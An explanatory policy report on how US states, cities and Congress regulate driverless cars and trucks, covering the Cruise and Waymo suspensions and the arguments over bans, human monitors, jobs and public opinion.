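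On October 2 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver might also have hit her, but one who knew she was under the car would not have driven on.

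Cruise's account to the regulators became a second problem. The DMV said Cruise showed it video of the impact and the first stop but not the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to show the full video, but that poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. The firm also concluded that the employees had not pointed out the dragging because they meant the video to show it.

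The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, finding that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The CPUC suspended the authorization it had given Cruise the same day. Cruise could still test in California with safety operators. Two days later, it stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country, although no other state had ordered it to.

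Cruise then faced federal penalties over its reports about the crash. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for leaving out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. Cruise had filed these reports under the crash-reporting system described earlier, which relies on companies to describe their own crashes.

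On December 10, 2024, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, into which it had put more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then, Cruise had resumed supervised driving in a few cities outside California, but the DMV had not restored its driverless permits.

The DMV never ordered Cruise to close, and it is hard to say how much the suspension contributed to the closure. Cruise lost its most important market and over a year of driverless operation while Waymo kept expanding, which partly caused the competition that GM cited. But GM was also losing large sums on Cruise before the crash, and a more patient owner could have rebuilt the service.

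The suspension applied only to Cruise. Waymo held the same kinds of permits and kept operating in California, and its Bay Area fleet has since grown to several times the size of Cruise's at its peak. A ban like British Columbia's would also have taken Waymo off the road, even though the company was not involved in the crash.

### Other suspensions

Before Cruise lost its California permit, Pony.ai, a robotaxi company with operations in California and China, lost its driverless testing permit there after one of its cars hit barriers in the road in 2021. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, a series of errors had switched off the automated driving system just before the collision. The company fixed the faulty code, and NHTSA accepted the repair without requiring it to retire the three affected vehicles. The state later let Pony.ai test again with safety operators, suspended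 it a second time over drivers with safety violations, and then reinstated it. By then, the company was moving its operations elsewhere.

The DMV's November 2026 order against Waymo was narrower, restricting its driverless freeway operations but not the rest of its service. The department found those operations to be an "imminent hazard" to the public, as Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The order also restricts Waymo's driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company can't test on freeways without a safety operator, even with no passengers aboard.

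The cars had repeatedly entered construction zones on Route 101 and Interstate 280. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which an officer slows traffic in all lanes (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The 2026 rules explicitly allow the DMV to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions where public safety requires it. The DMV can therefore address a problem confined to freeways without ending hundreds of thousands of rides a week on city streets.

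Waymo's own freeway pause and recall earlier in the year had not solved the problem. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) traced the recall to 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area during April and May. Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix first, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo had decided for itself when the software was ready, and the new incidents showed that it had decided too early. Under the DMV's order, the company must convince the state before its cars can return.

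The order also affected service outside California. Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. California had no power over freeways in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but the cars there run similar software, and a company that kept using it on those freeways would have had trouble defending that decision after the next crash. Cruise had also stopped nationwide after a California order, though the state's regulator had no legal power to make it stop elsewhere.

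### California's prohibition on heavy driverless trucks

While California was licensing robotaxis, its rules excluded self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. The exclusion covered nearly every long-distance freight truck, even with a safety operator behind the wheel. Because it was a DMV regulation, the DMV could remove it without a vote of the legislature.

In 2023 legislators passed their own restriction, a bill against driverless operation of heavy vehicles, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom argued that the bill was unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority to write rules for the industry, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Driverless trucks stayed off the road after the veto because the DMV's exclusion still applied, but the decision was left to the DMV, which later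 reversed its position.

The change took 20 months from first draft to approval. The California DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and a formal proposal in April 2025, held a hearing that June, and released two revised versions for comment over the following winter, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the final rules on April 28, 2026.

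By then the industry had built up in Texas. Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Kodiak, based in Mountain View, California, used its driverless trucks in the oil fields of West Texas. The California rule did not stop Kodiak from developing driverless trucks, but it meant that the driving and much of the related hiring took place in Texas.

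But Texas also has heavy freight traffic, long stretches of interstate and little snow, so some companies would probably have started there even without California's prohibition. The prohibition does explain why they did not also run trucks in California.

Lifting the prohibition has not immediately put driverless freight trucks on California's roads. A heavy vehicle needs 500,000 miles of testing in each of two phases, ten times the requirement for a car. Covington notes that only 200,000 of the million miles have to be in California, so a company could drive up to 800,000 in Texas or another state. Driverless trucks must stop at weigh stations, as other trucks do. The new rules still generally exclude heavy vehicles that carry passengers, although public bodies and universities may operate small driverless transit vehicles.

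The California branch of the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, has promised to challenge the rules in court. If a court struck down the heavy-vehicle rules, the exclusion could return. Trucking companies may hesitate to build depots in California while that is possible.

Cruise lost its permission within weeks of a crash and never resumed driverless service in California. Truck companies got permission after years of waiting, although they had not shown the state a record on its roads. In both cases the DMV made the decisive change without a new law. New York's governor could not do the same for robotaxis because the steering-wheel rule is a statute, which only the legislature can repeal.

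### State laws that bar city bans

A 2017 Texas law keeps cities from regulating robotaxis, so an Austin ordinance like the one in Minneapolis would be void. Arizona also reserves the decision for the state, so Phoenix and Tempe cannot ban the cars. The state's governor allowed testing on public roads by executive order in 2015, and the legislature wrote rules for driverless cars into law in 2021.

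A state that overrides its cities may still restrict driverless vehicles itself. In 2025 Texas legislators passed SB 2807, which requires companies to get state authorization before they operate driverless vehicles commercially and lets the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles suspend that authorization. In that respect Texas moved closer to California's system, though with much lighter conditions. Austin's staff can send their incident reports to the state, which, unlike the city, can suspend a company's authorization.

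Companies like preemption because one set of rules covers a whole metropolitan area. Dallas and its suburbs contain dozens of municipalities, and if one of them required a safety operator, a robotaxi could hardly cross the region without one. But these laws also let companies ignore advice from city officials, who know which streets flood and where the fire engines come out.

The District of Columbia is not part of a state, so its council can create a permit system, cap fleets and refuse companies altogether, all powers that Los Angeles lacks. But Congress can overrule the council, so Allen's bill included time for a congressional review.

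### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered overriding the states for almost a decade. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never passed it. The bill would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles but left licensing, registration and traffic law to them.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, H.R. 7390, would set federal safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and let manufacturers build cars without steering wheels or other manual controls. A House panel advanced it on February 10, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill has supporters in both parties. An industry group representing Waymo and carmakers has lobbied for it, and unions oppose it.

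How much the act would change depends on how courts interpret the override. Federal law already prevents states from setting a different standard for any part of a vehicle that a federal standard covers. Covington suggests this may be enough to override two of California's new requirements, a voice link for emergency crews and a light showing that the automated system is on. A broader override could extend to California's permits, including the power the DMV used to take Waymo off the freeways. New York's steering-wheel law would be a harder case because it regulates driving rather than how cars are built. A court might uphold it as ordinary traffic law, or might find that it makes a federally approved car impossible to use.

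Rules for automated vehicles could also pass as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a House bill to renew federal highway and transit programs. Lawmakers are under pressure to renew those programs whatever they think of robotaxis, so the rules could pass even if a separate bill stalled. The effect on states would depend on the final text. A rule limited to interstate trucking, for example, would not affect city robotaxi services.

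Congress had not passed any law on autonomous vehicles by mid-July 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026), and neither bill appears to have become law since. A driverless car that is legal in Phoenix is still illegal in Manhattan, and federal law does not require either place to change its rules.

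## The case for letting driverless cars operate now

Supporters of immediate deployment argue that driverless cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do, so a government that keeps them out is choosing more injuries. Most supporters still want rules. The industry is asking Congress for a federal law, and the physicians who back it want mandatory crash reporting. But they want the cars to carry passengers while regulators collect the evidence.

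### Who makes the case

Waymo makes this case most often and has the most to gain from it. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Uber and General Motors, makes it for the wider industry. Its chief executive made the case to a Senate committee in February 2026 (Farrah, 2026, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*). When New York's governor dropped her robotaxi plan, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress and used to lead public policy at Google, said that New Yorkers "deserve the same proven protections" as people in Arizona, California and Texas, according to WGY.

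In May 2026, neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin and cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter supporting self-driving cars. Eighteen other clinicians initially signed it, including a former U.S. surgeon general. Slotkin says neither he nor Topol is being paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in a self-driving company, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). Several disability groups, including the National Federation of the Blind and the United Spinal Association, have joined industry groups in a coalition called United for Autonomy.

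Elected officials who have blocked restrictions don't always claim that driverless cars are ready. Mayor Frey vetoed the Minneapolis ordinance but called for "thoughtful regulation for safety", MPR News reported. Governor Newsom vetoed California's truck bill because he thought the DMV could handle the matter.

The argument has five premises:

1. Human drivers kill and injure people at a known rate.
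2. Driverless fleets have a measured rate that is lower.
3. Each month of delay therefore costs injuries that the cars would have prevented.
4. A required safety operator removes the reason for the service, so it delays the benefit as a ban would.
5. Rules that differ from place to place slow everyone down.

### The toll of human driving

More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or over 100 a day. Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths* adds that 5.1 million crash injuries needed medical attention in 2023. "If this was a disease, we would have declared war," Slotkin told New Hampshire Public Radio in *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025).

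Farrah blames human behavior for most of this and cites a federal study in which more than 55 percent of the people injured or killed tested positive for alcohol or another drug. A positive test doesn't show that the drug caused the crash, or even that the person was driving, but nobody in this debate disputes that people often drive drunk, tired or distracted.

Robotaxis are not the only way to reduce road deaths. "We should also care about traffic safety when we're not discussing automated driving," the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the same Senate committee (Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*). A city can redesign a dangerous intersection or enforce its speed limits without waiting for Waymo, and the physicians agree that such measures deserve more money. The national death toll also includes deaths on rural roads that no robotaxi serves, so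 how strongly it supports deployment depends on how many of the deaths happen on trips that robotaxis could take over.

### The lower crash rate

Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars had been in 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions, and a later release put the figure at 94 percent. Advocates treat these figures as settled, and the physicians write that the safety data has "reached a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore".

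Nearly all of that data comes from one company. Axios points out that Waymo's own employees wrote the peer-reviewed study that the physicians cite. An outside study, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in July 2026, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo's cars, according to Rogelberg. But the physicians concede in their letter that only Waymo publishes crash counts alongside miles driven and a matched human benchmark. They ask governments to encourage deployment "where the data supports it", which is a good argument for giving Waymo a permit, but not yet for giving the same permit to Tesla or Zoox.

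The safety record may not carry over to new places either. Boston's chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, accepted in 2025 that there was evidence that self-driving cars are safer on average, but said the evidence didn't quite apply to a city with such complicated streets (WBUR, 2025). At the time, Waymo had not validated its cars to drive in snow without a human driver.

Averages can also hide particular failures. When Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's record before the Senate committee, federal agencies were investigating a Waymo that had struck a child near a school and others that had driven past school buses during loading and unloading (Shepardson, 2026, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*).

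Advocates sometimes overstate the safety gains too. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, credited Waymo with a 96 percent reduction in crashes with any reported injury. Farrah gives that figure only for injury crashes at intersections. The case for letting driverless cars operate now depends on whether they crash less often than people driving the same streets in the same conditions, and whether this is also true for companies that have published little data.

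### The cost of waiting

Slotkin compares the situation to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who quotes the passage in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, wrote that Slotkin's essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo". A more serious problem with the comparison is that Waymo chose where to drive and analyzed much of the data itself. A trial assigns patients to treatments at random, and the people who decide whether to stop it are usually independent of the manufacturer. Stopping a trial early also helps only the tested drug get approved, not others of the same type.

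The harm done by a delay depends on how many driverless cars it keeps off the road. Waymo estimated in March that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or around 45 a year. At that rate, 200 cars would prevent perhaps two or three a year. That matters a great deal to the people who would have been hurt, but it is far fewer than one might expect from the national toll.

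Larger estimates are based on larger fleets. Farrah cites a Chamber of Progress study which found that replacing 1.3 percent of California's drivers with autonomous vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, and that replacing 13 percent could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers prevents only about three times as many deaths, so the study seems to assume that the most dangerous drivers are replaced first. But robotaxis would replace many careful drivers as well as some drunk ones.

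A similar problem affects City Journal's estimate that Waymo would have prevented 11 of the 135 road deaths in Washington, D.C., if it had been allowed to operate there since the start of 2023. Its cars would have had to do about a twelfth of the city's driving to prevent that many deaths, unless they had replaced unusually dangerous driving, but Waymo had only about 700 cars in the whole country in early 2025.

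A local ban may also shift the safety benefit to other cities. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, expects companies to push cities with barriers further down their rollout schedules (The Daily Upside's *Will Boston Wage War on Waymo?*). While cars are scarce, one that can't run in Boston will probably run somewhere else and prevent crashes there. The country as a whole therefore loses little from Boston's loss until companies have more cars than the permissive cities can use. To estimate the harm from a month of delay, one would need to know which drivers the cars would have replaced that month, and for how many miles.

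### Why advocates call a human-monitor rule a ban

Waymo's Adam Lane called the Minneapolis ordinance a "de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". His colleague Matthew Walsh described Boston's proposal as "an unprecedented ban", according to The Daily Upside. Both measures, however, would let self-driving cars operate with a person on board.

Advocates use it mainly because of the monitors' wages, which add to the cost of sensors, computers and remote staff. A car that runs 16 hours a day needs two eight-hour shifts of monitors, and a company can't expand faster than it can hire them. Some vehicles could not comply at all. The Minneapolis ordinance would have required monitors to have "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration", Rogelberg reported, which would have ruled out cars without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's.

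Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* calls the Boston requirement "effectively a ban on driverless vehicles". That is literally true even without the economic argument, because a car with a safety operator is not driverless.

The rule's supporters see the monitor as a temporary safeguard. Council member Robin Wonsley called it "very basic protection" while Minneapolis worked on fuller rules, according to MPR News. Waymo itself puts people behind the wheel when it enters a new city, and California lets companies charge for rides with a safety operator on board. So the requirement would delay a driverless service if it lasted a year or two, and would prevent one, as Waymo says, only if it were permanent.

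Calling the rule a ban describes its commercial effect but doesn't show that the rule is wrong. If monitors prevented many serious crashes, a city could reasonably accept losing the service. The safety case for the rule therefore depends on whether a person watching a system that rarely fails can step in when it does. That question matters less to people who want the rule for other reasons. The sponsors of Boston's rule say it is needed to protect drivers' jobs, according to Reason (2025), and crash statistics can't settle that claim.

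### Differing local rules

Lawmakers in 25 states had introduced more than 65 bills on self-driving technology by August 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says that differing state laws have slowed adoption because companies struggle to operate across state lines (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*). Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, asked for a consistent approach across all 50 states, according to The Washington Times (2026). Farrah adds that leaving the matter to the states helps China's effort to dominate the world market.

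The industry's growth casts some doubt on this premise. Waymo's fleet grew more than fivefold between early 2025 and the fall of 2026 without any new federal law, and Farrah says in the same testimony that the United States leads the world. Car production, mapping and winter driving may have limited the company more than state law did, at least outside places such as New York that shut it out completely. One national rule might have produced faster growth, but nobody in the Senate hearing offered a measurement of this.

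State and local officials also want to keep their powers. Groups representing governors, state legislators, counties and mayors have jointly urged Congress to preserve their authority over the roads, according to the state highway officials' association's AASHTO Journal. In San Diego, transportation officials renewed their call for local control in November 2026, after California's freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Minneapolis's mayor wanted the state to take the lead, but the city still wrote to legislators to oppose a clause in a state bill that would have stopped cities from regulating the cars at all (City of Minneapolis, 2026).

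A uniform rule could also be strict. TTD (2026), which represents transportation unions, complains about the patchwork too, but it wants enforceable federal standards centered on workers. If Congress replaced the patchwork with a requirement for a human in every car, the industry would be worse off than it is now.

### The standard for human drivers

Advocates also argue that keeping driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect holds them to a standard that states have never applied to people. A state licenses a teenager after a short test, without requiring proof of a lower crash rate than the average driver's. Many licensed adults could not meet that requirement, yet they may drive while a car with a better record than theirs may not.

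The National Federation of the Blind of Maryland told state legislators that a self-driving car will not drive drunk, text or fall asleep. It also objected to the attention given to a car that got lost in an airport parking lot, arguing that people make such mistakes too. City Journal complains that critics in Washington never named a standard that Waymo could meet. That complaint was fair, since a company can't satisfy a requirement that nobody has written down. The failed D.C. bill would have set such a standard with its 75,000-mile driverless test.

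There are good reasons to examine software more closely than a teenage driver, though. A bad software version can put the same mistake into thousands of cars on the same day, rather than just one. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The licensing system also relies on punishing individual drivers, who can lose their license or go to prison for driving recklessly. It is much less clear who should be held responsible for a robotaxi's driving.

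So the argument is a good reply to anyone who demands that driverless cars never crash, or who would ban them over one crash when human drivers cause thousands. It doesn't rule out extra tests for faults that a whole fleet shares. How strict those tests should be depends on how often such faults cause serious harm, which a good average safety record so far can't fully show.

### Access for disabled riders

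Blind people can't get driver's licenses, and many other disabled people can't drive. The Chamber of Progress (2024) told New York legislators that, for these people, safe autonomous vehicles "can't arrive fast enough". Some ride-hailing drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs. Supporters in Minnesota argue that driverless cars would end this discrimination, according to MPR News. If a human monitor had to be in the car, that person might also object to the dog.

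This argument depends less on crash data than the injury argument does. The cars have to be acceptably safe, but they don't have to be safer than human drivers, because the benefit is the trip itself. If a blind person takes a robotaxi to a concert instead of staying home, the trip may be worth a great deal to them, even though it replaces no human driving and so prevents no crash.

Access also depends on how the cars and the laws are designed. In a *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders*, the National Federation of the Blind asked Congress to forbid rules requiring a driver's license to hail or use a fully autonomous vehicle. A leader of the federation warned in The Hill that fair licensing and controls that blind passengers can use would each achieve little without the other. Other passengers need a person to fold a wheelchair or walk them to the door, which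 a driverless car can't do. A city that permits robotaxis could require companies to offer wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but it would still have to find out whether disabled residents got more rides.

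## The case for banning them or keeping a human on board

People who want to ban driverless cars, or to keep a person in every one, make four main arguments. Pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to be part of a test. A person in the car can handle things that software can't. People who drive for a living would lose their jobs while a few companies profited. And a fleet would be hard to remove once a city relied on it.

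| Argument | If the cars were perfectly safe | What could change a holder's mind |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | The risk would be gone, but residents could still want a say over their streets | A good safety record on the risk; a local vote on the say |
| A person on board | Nobody would need to take over the driving, but passengers might still need help | Evidence that safety operators prevent few crashes and that remote staff cope with emergencies |
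| Lost livelihoods | Unaffected | Evidence that drivers find comparable work or get fair compensation |
| Hard to remove | Matters only if the cars do some other harm, such as to jobs | Governments withdrawing permission from large fleets when they need to |

Opponents often make several of these arguments at once. After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, leaders of the California Teamsters (2026) called the crash "emblematic" of Big Tech's goal of replacing skilled workers with AI. But the crash is evidence only about safety, since Waymo's cars would compete with taxi drivers even if they never hit anyone again.

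Reason's *The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher* (2025) concludes that safety is not the union's principal concern. That may be right, but a union can worry about both safety and jobs, and wanting to protect jobs doesn't make its safety argument wrong. Still, better crash data alone probably won't persuade the Teamsters, because jobs are also at stake.

### Who wants a ban or a human on board

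The Teamsters, a union with 1.3 million members in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, lead the opposition. By May 2026, labor groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had blocked bills favorable to self-driving companies in at least eight states that year (Williams, 2026, *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*). A Teamsters spokesman said the union would fight any "dangerous" bill that didn't both require human operators and let local communities set their own rules.

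In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild supports an outright ban, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). A ban would protect the Guild's drivers from Waymo, but it would also protect Uber, which backs the Guild.

Some local politicians agree with the unions, including the sponsors in Boston and Minneapolis and Sameer Kanal, a city councilor in Portland, Oregon. Kanal wants the city code to require a human driver in every vehicle (Pickar 2026, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*). The columnist David Zipper argues that cities should be skeptical of robotaxis (2026, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*).

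### Consent

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the pedestrians it encounters haven't chosen to take part. In *Statement for the Record*, Greg Regan (2026) complained to a Senate committee on behalf of the AFL-CIO's transportation unions that foreign companies could use citizens as "guinea pigs" to train their technology. He also objected that American companies could keep expanding to new areas without first showing the federal government that their cars met minimum safety standards. Understanding AI reported that Boston councilor Benjamin Weber objected that Waymo had started mapping the city's streets in detail without a "community process beforehand". The mapping cars had human drivers and were about as dangerous as any other car, so his objection was about who gets to decide rather than about safety.

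One reply is that people don't individually consent to most dangers on the road. Pedestrians haven't agreed to share the street with learner drivers or new models of truck either. Elected governments give permission on everyone's behalf, as California's legislature did for self-driving cars in 2012.

This reply works less well where a state has taken the decision away from its cities. Austin residents can't elect a council that will refuse robotaxis, because Texas law doesn't let any council refuse them. In January 2026 a motorcyclists' group, ABATE of Illinois, paid for a survey of 503 likely voters in the Illinois parts of the Chicago and St. Louis areas. In the survey, 58 percent wanted cities to be able to regulate driverless taxis and 34 percent did not (Miller 2026, *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis*). The pollsters told respondents about Waymo cars passing stopped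 school buses, which may have raised the 58 percent figure.

A safety operator may make a test safer but doesn't solve the consent problem, because pedestrians haven't agreed to a supervised test either. Someone whose main concern is consent should want a local vote or a council decision, and should accept driverless cars if voters or the council approve them.

### What a person on board could do

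Regan argues that every technology eventually malfunctions and that nobody can program a car for every emergency, including violence on board or a passenger's medical crisis. He adds that software often struggles with human cues, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Massachusetts unions make a similar case for a state bill that would require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle to monitor it and intervene if necessary, according to Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025).

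These examples involve two different jobs. A backup driver takes over when the software makes a mistake, and researchers can measure how well people do that. An attendant helps the passengers, who could need help even in a car that drives perfectly. Remote staff can call an ambulance or send the car to a hospital, but they can't give first aid.

But an attendant doesn't need a driver's license or a seat behind the wheel. A city that wanted help for passengers could require companies to offer an attendant on request, which would cost much less than putting a monitor in every car. Regan's case, which relies partly on a 2022 Carnegie Mellon University policy brief on public transit, is also stronger for buses than for robotaxis. A bus may carry dozens of strangers with nobody else in charge, while a robotaxi usually carries one person or a group who know each other.

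Some passengers would rather ride alone. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 51 percent of Americans listed the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, but 30 percent listed a lower risk of harm from a human driver as an advantage.

### Jobs, and who gets the money

Teamsters president Sean O'Brien told a Senate subcommittee that driving is the most common occupation for American men without a college degree, in a category that includes truck drivers and drivers who also sell goods (*Testimony of Sean M. O'Brien*, 2025). Unions have warned that self-driving vehicles could affect as many as 3 million transportation workers (Transportation Trades Department, *Labor Principles for Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, 2021). That figure covers far more than taxis and includes people who would keep their jobs but have lower pay or different duties.

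Rogelberg reports that autonomous vehicles had less than 1 percent of the American rideshare market in 2025 and that Goldman Sachs expects them to have about 8 percent by 2030. But the losses would fall mostly on drivers in the cities where the cars operate, who could lose much of their income as they get fewer trips, long before they quit driving.

Minneapolis council member Jamal Osman also told MPR News that drivers spend their earnings on rent and groceries in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Uber and Lyft already take part of each fare to California, and robotaxis need local people to clean, charge and repair them. Still, a driver's earnings are probably the largest part of the fare that stays in Minneapolis, and a driverless service eliminates them.

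Chris Urmson, who runs the driverless truck company Aurora, says truck drivers could move into dispatch or running freight terminals, according to Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025). That might work for employees of a large trucking company, but an Uber driver is usually an independent contractor, with no employer to offer a different job. Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* objects that protecting drivers by requiring a human on board makes riders give up safer, cheaper trips for someone else's benefit. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but riders' savings don't by themselves help a driver who still owes money on a car.

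A human-monitor rule is a strange way to save these jobs. If Waymo is right that the rule amounts to a ban, companies won't hire any monitors, and the rule helps drivers only by keeping a competitor out. If companies accept the rule, it creates minimum-wage monitoring jobs, which may not go to the people who lost work.

### Levies, retraining and contracts

A city could instead let the cars in and use some of the revenue to help drivers. Portland councilor Mitch Green wants companies to pay for retraining and warned that "the fees are going to be large", Pickar reported. Washington's failed bill would initially have set aside a quarter of its net fee revenue for this.

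Green is probably right about the size of the fees. A Waymo car averages roughly 160 miles a day, judging by the company's fleet and mileage in September. At that rate, the 800 cars allowed under Washington's proposed cap would have driven about 47 million miles a year, and the fee of 7.5 cents a mile would have raised about $3.5 million. A quarter of that is less than $900,000, which would cover fewer than 900 drivers if $1,000 were spent on each.

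Paying monitors $15 an hour for two eight-hour shifts would cost a company $240 a day, or about $1.50 for each of those 160 miles, which is 20 times the fee Washington proposed. A city could therefore charge several times that fee, give the money to drivers, and still leave the company much better off than under a monitor rule. Unlike a fixed retraining grant, the levy would raise more money as the cars took more of the market. It could also fund cash payments, which might help a driver close to retirement more than a course would. But a council could set the levy so high that it worked as a ban.

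Unions tend to want retraining as well as human operators. The Transportation Trades Department and the Teamsters asked for both in their joint principles, according to Fleet News Daily's *Teamsters, Transportation Trades Announce Worker-First AV Legislative Framework*.

Some drivers can protect themselves by contract. According to Reason, the Teamsters' freight agreement for 2023 to 2028 stops ABF Freight, which employs 7,000 truck drivers, from replacing union drivers with autonomous vehicles. That protects union members without stopping other companies from using the technology. Most rideshare drivers have no such contract, so they depend more on legislation.

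### Whether a city could change its mind

Boston's Erin Murphy wanted the city to hear from everyone "before anything happens that we can't turn back from", according to Understanding AI. A city can remove a robotaxi fleet, but doing so gets harder once thousands of people use the cars to get to work and companies have paid for depots and chargers. An official who wants to remove the cars will face many angry riders by then, and many of the taxi drivers who would have supported removal may have left the business.

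The law can also make the decision harder to reverse. Portland's councilors want rules in place before the state legislature meets in 2027, because they fear it will override the city. Bloch, testifying to Congress for the Teamsters, asked that state and local authorities have the power to revoke a company's permission after dangerous incidents.

California has shown that a government with this power can use it quickly. When the state suspended Cruise, the company's driverless cars came off the road at once, and in November 2026 the state removed Waymo's from the freeways. But both orders were about safety, and neither ended a citywide service as large as the one Waymo now has in San Francisco. They don't show that a government could remove a popular and safe fleet for putting drivers out of work.

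Permits that expire could make it easier to reverse a decision to allow self-driving cars. If a company's permit ended after three years unless the council renewed it, opponents wouldn't have to assemble a majority to remove the cars. A fleet cap would also limit how many people came to depend on the service before the renewal vote. These measures address much of the worry about reversibility without banning every car, although renewal could become automatic in practice.

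The share of San Francisco voters who supported allowing driverless passenger service rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). The later figure comes from a survey of 802 voters, and GrowSF is an advocacy group that welcomes the cars. A later San Francisco Chronicle poll, which let respondents express mixed feelings, found that 42 percent considered self-driving cars "a good thing" and 18 percent reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

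Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher says that opinion "completely flips" once people can use the cars, and that this is why opponents try to keep the public from experiencing them (MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo*). An opponent could cite the same shift as evidence that a fleet is hard to remove. If most residents come to like the service, that is a good answer to anyone who predicted they would regret it, but it doesn't help the drivers, who would be outvoted.

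### What surveys find

Most Americans don't want robotaxis where they live. In September 2025, YouGov asked 1,164 adult citizens whether they would "support or oppose allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town". 58 percent would oppose it, 24 percent would support it and 19 percent weren't sure. YouGov drew the respondents from a volunteer online panel and weighted the results to match the population, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. Opinion may have warmed slightly since then, as the share enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars rose from 25 percent to 32 percent in YouGov's May 2026 survey.

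In a newer Canadian survey, the polling company Liaison Strategies asked Toronto residents separately about testing and driverless service. It reached 1,000 residents by automated phone calls on November 14 and 15, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Sixty-four percent supported letting Waymo test with a human driver, while 36 percent supported paid rides without one and 51 percent opposed them (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). When asked what should happen next, 35 percent chose more testing with a driver and no public driverless rides, 30 percent driverless rides in selected areas, 11 percent an ongoing paid service, and 18 percent an end to all testing.

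These answers support keeping a human on board for now much more than they support banning the technology. The survey also suggests that even without a ban, drivers might keep many of their customers. When both rides were $20, 71 percent chose a car with a driver and 15 percent chose Waymo. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, its share rose to 27 percent. People may choose differently on a rainy night when the Waymo is closer, but a preference that strong would slow drivers' loss of work.

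The way a survey asks about jobs makes a large difference. YouGov let Americans select every disadvantage they saw in driverless taxis, and 60 percent selected job losses, while 65 percent selected technical malfunctions. The GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) limited respondents in London to three concerns, and 25 percent chose job losses, while 48 percent chose the car's ability to handle unexpected situations. The two populations may differ, but many people apparently care about drivers' jobs but worry more about other things.

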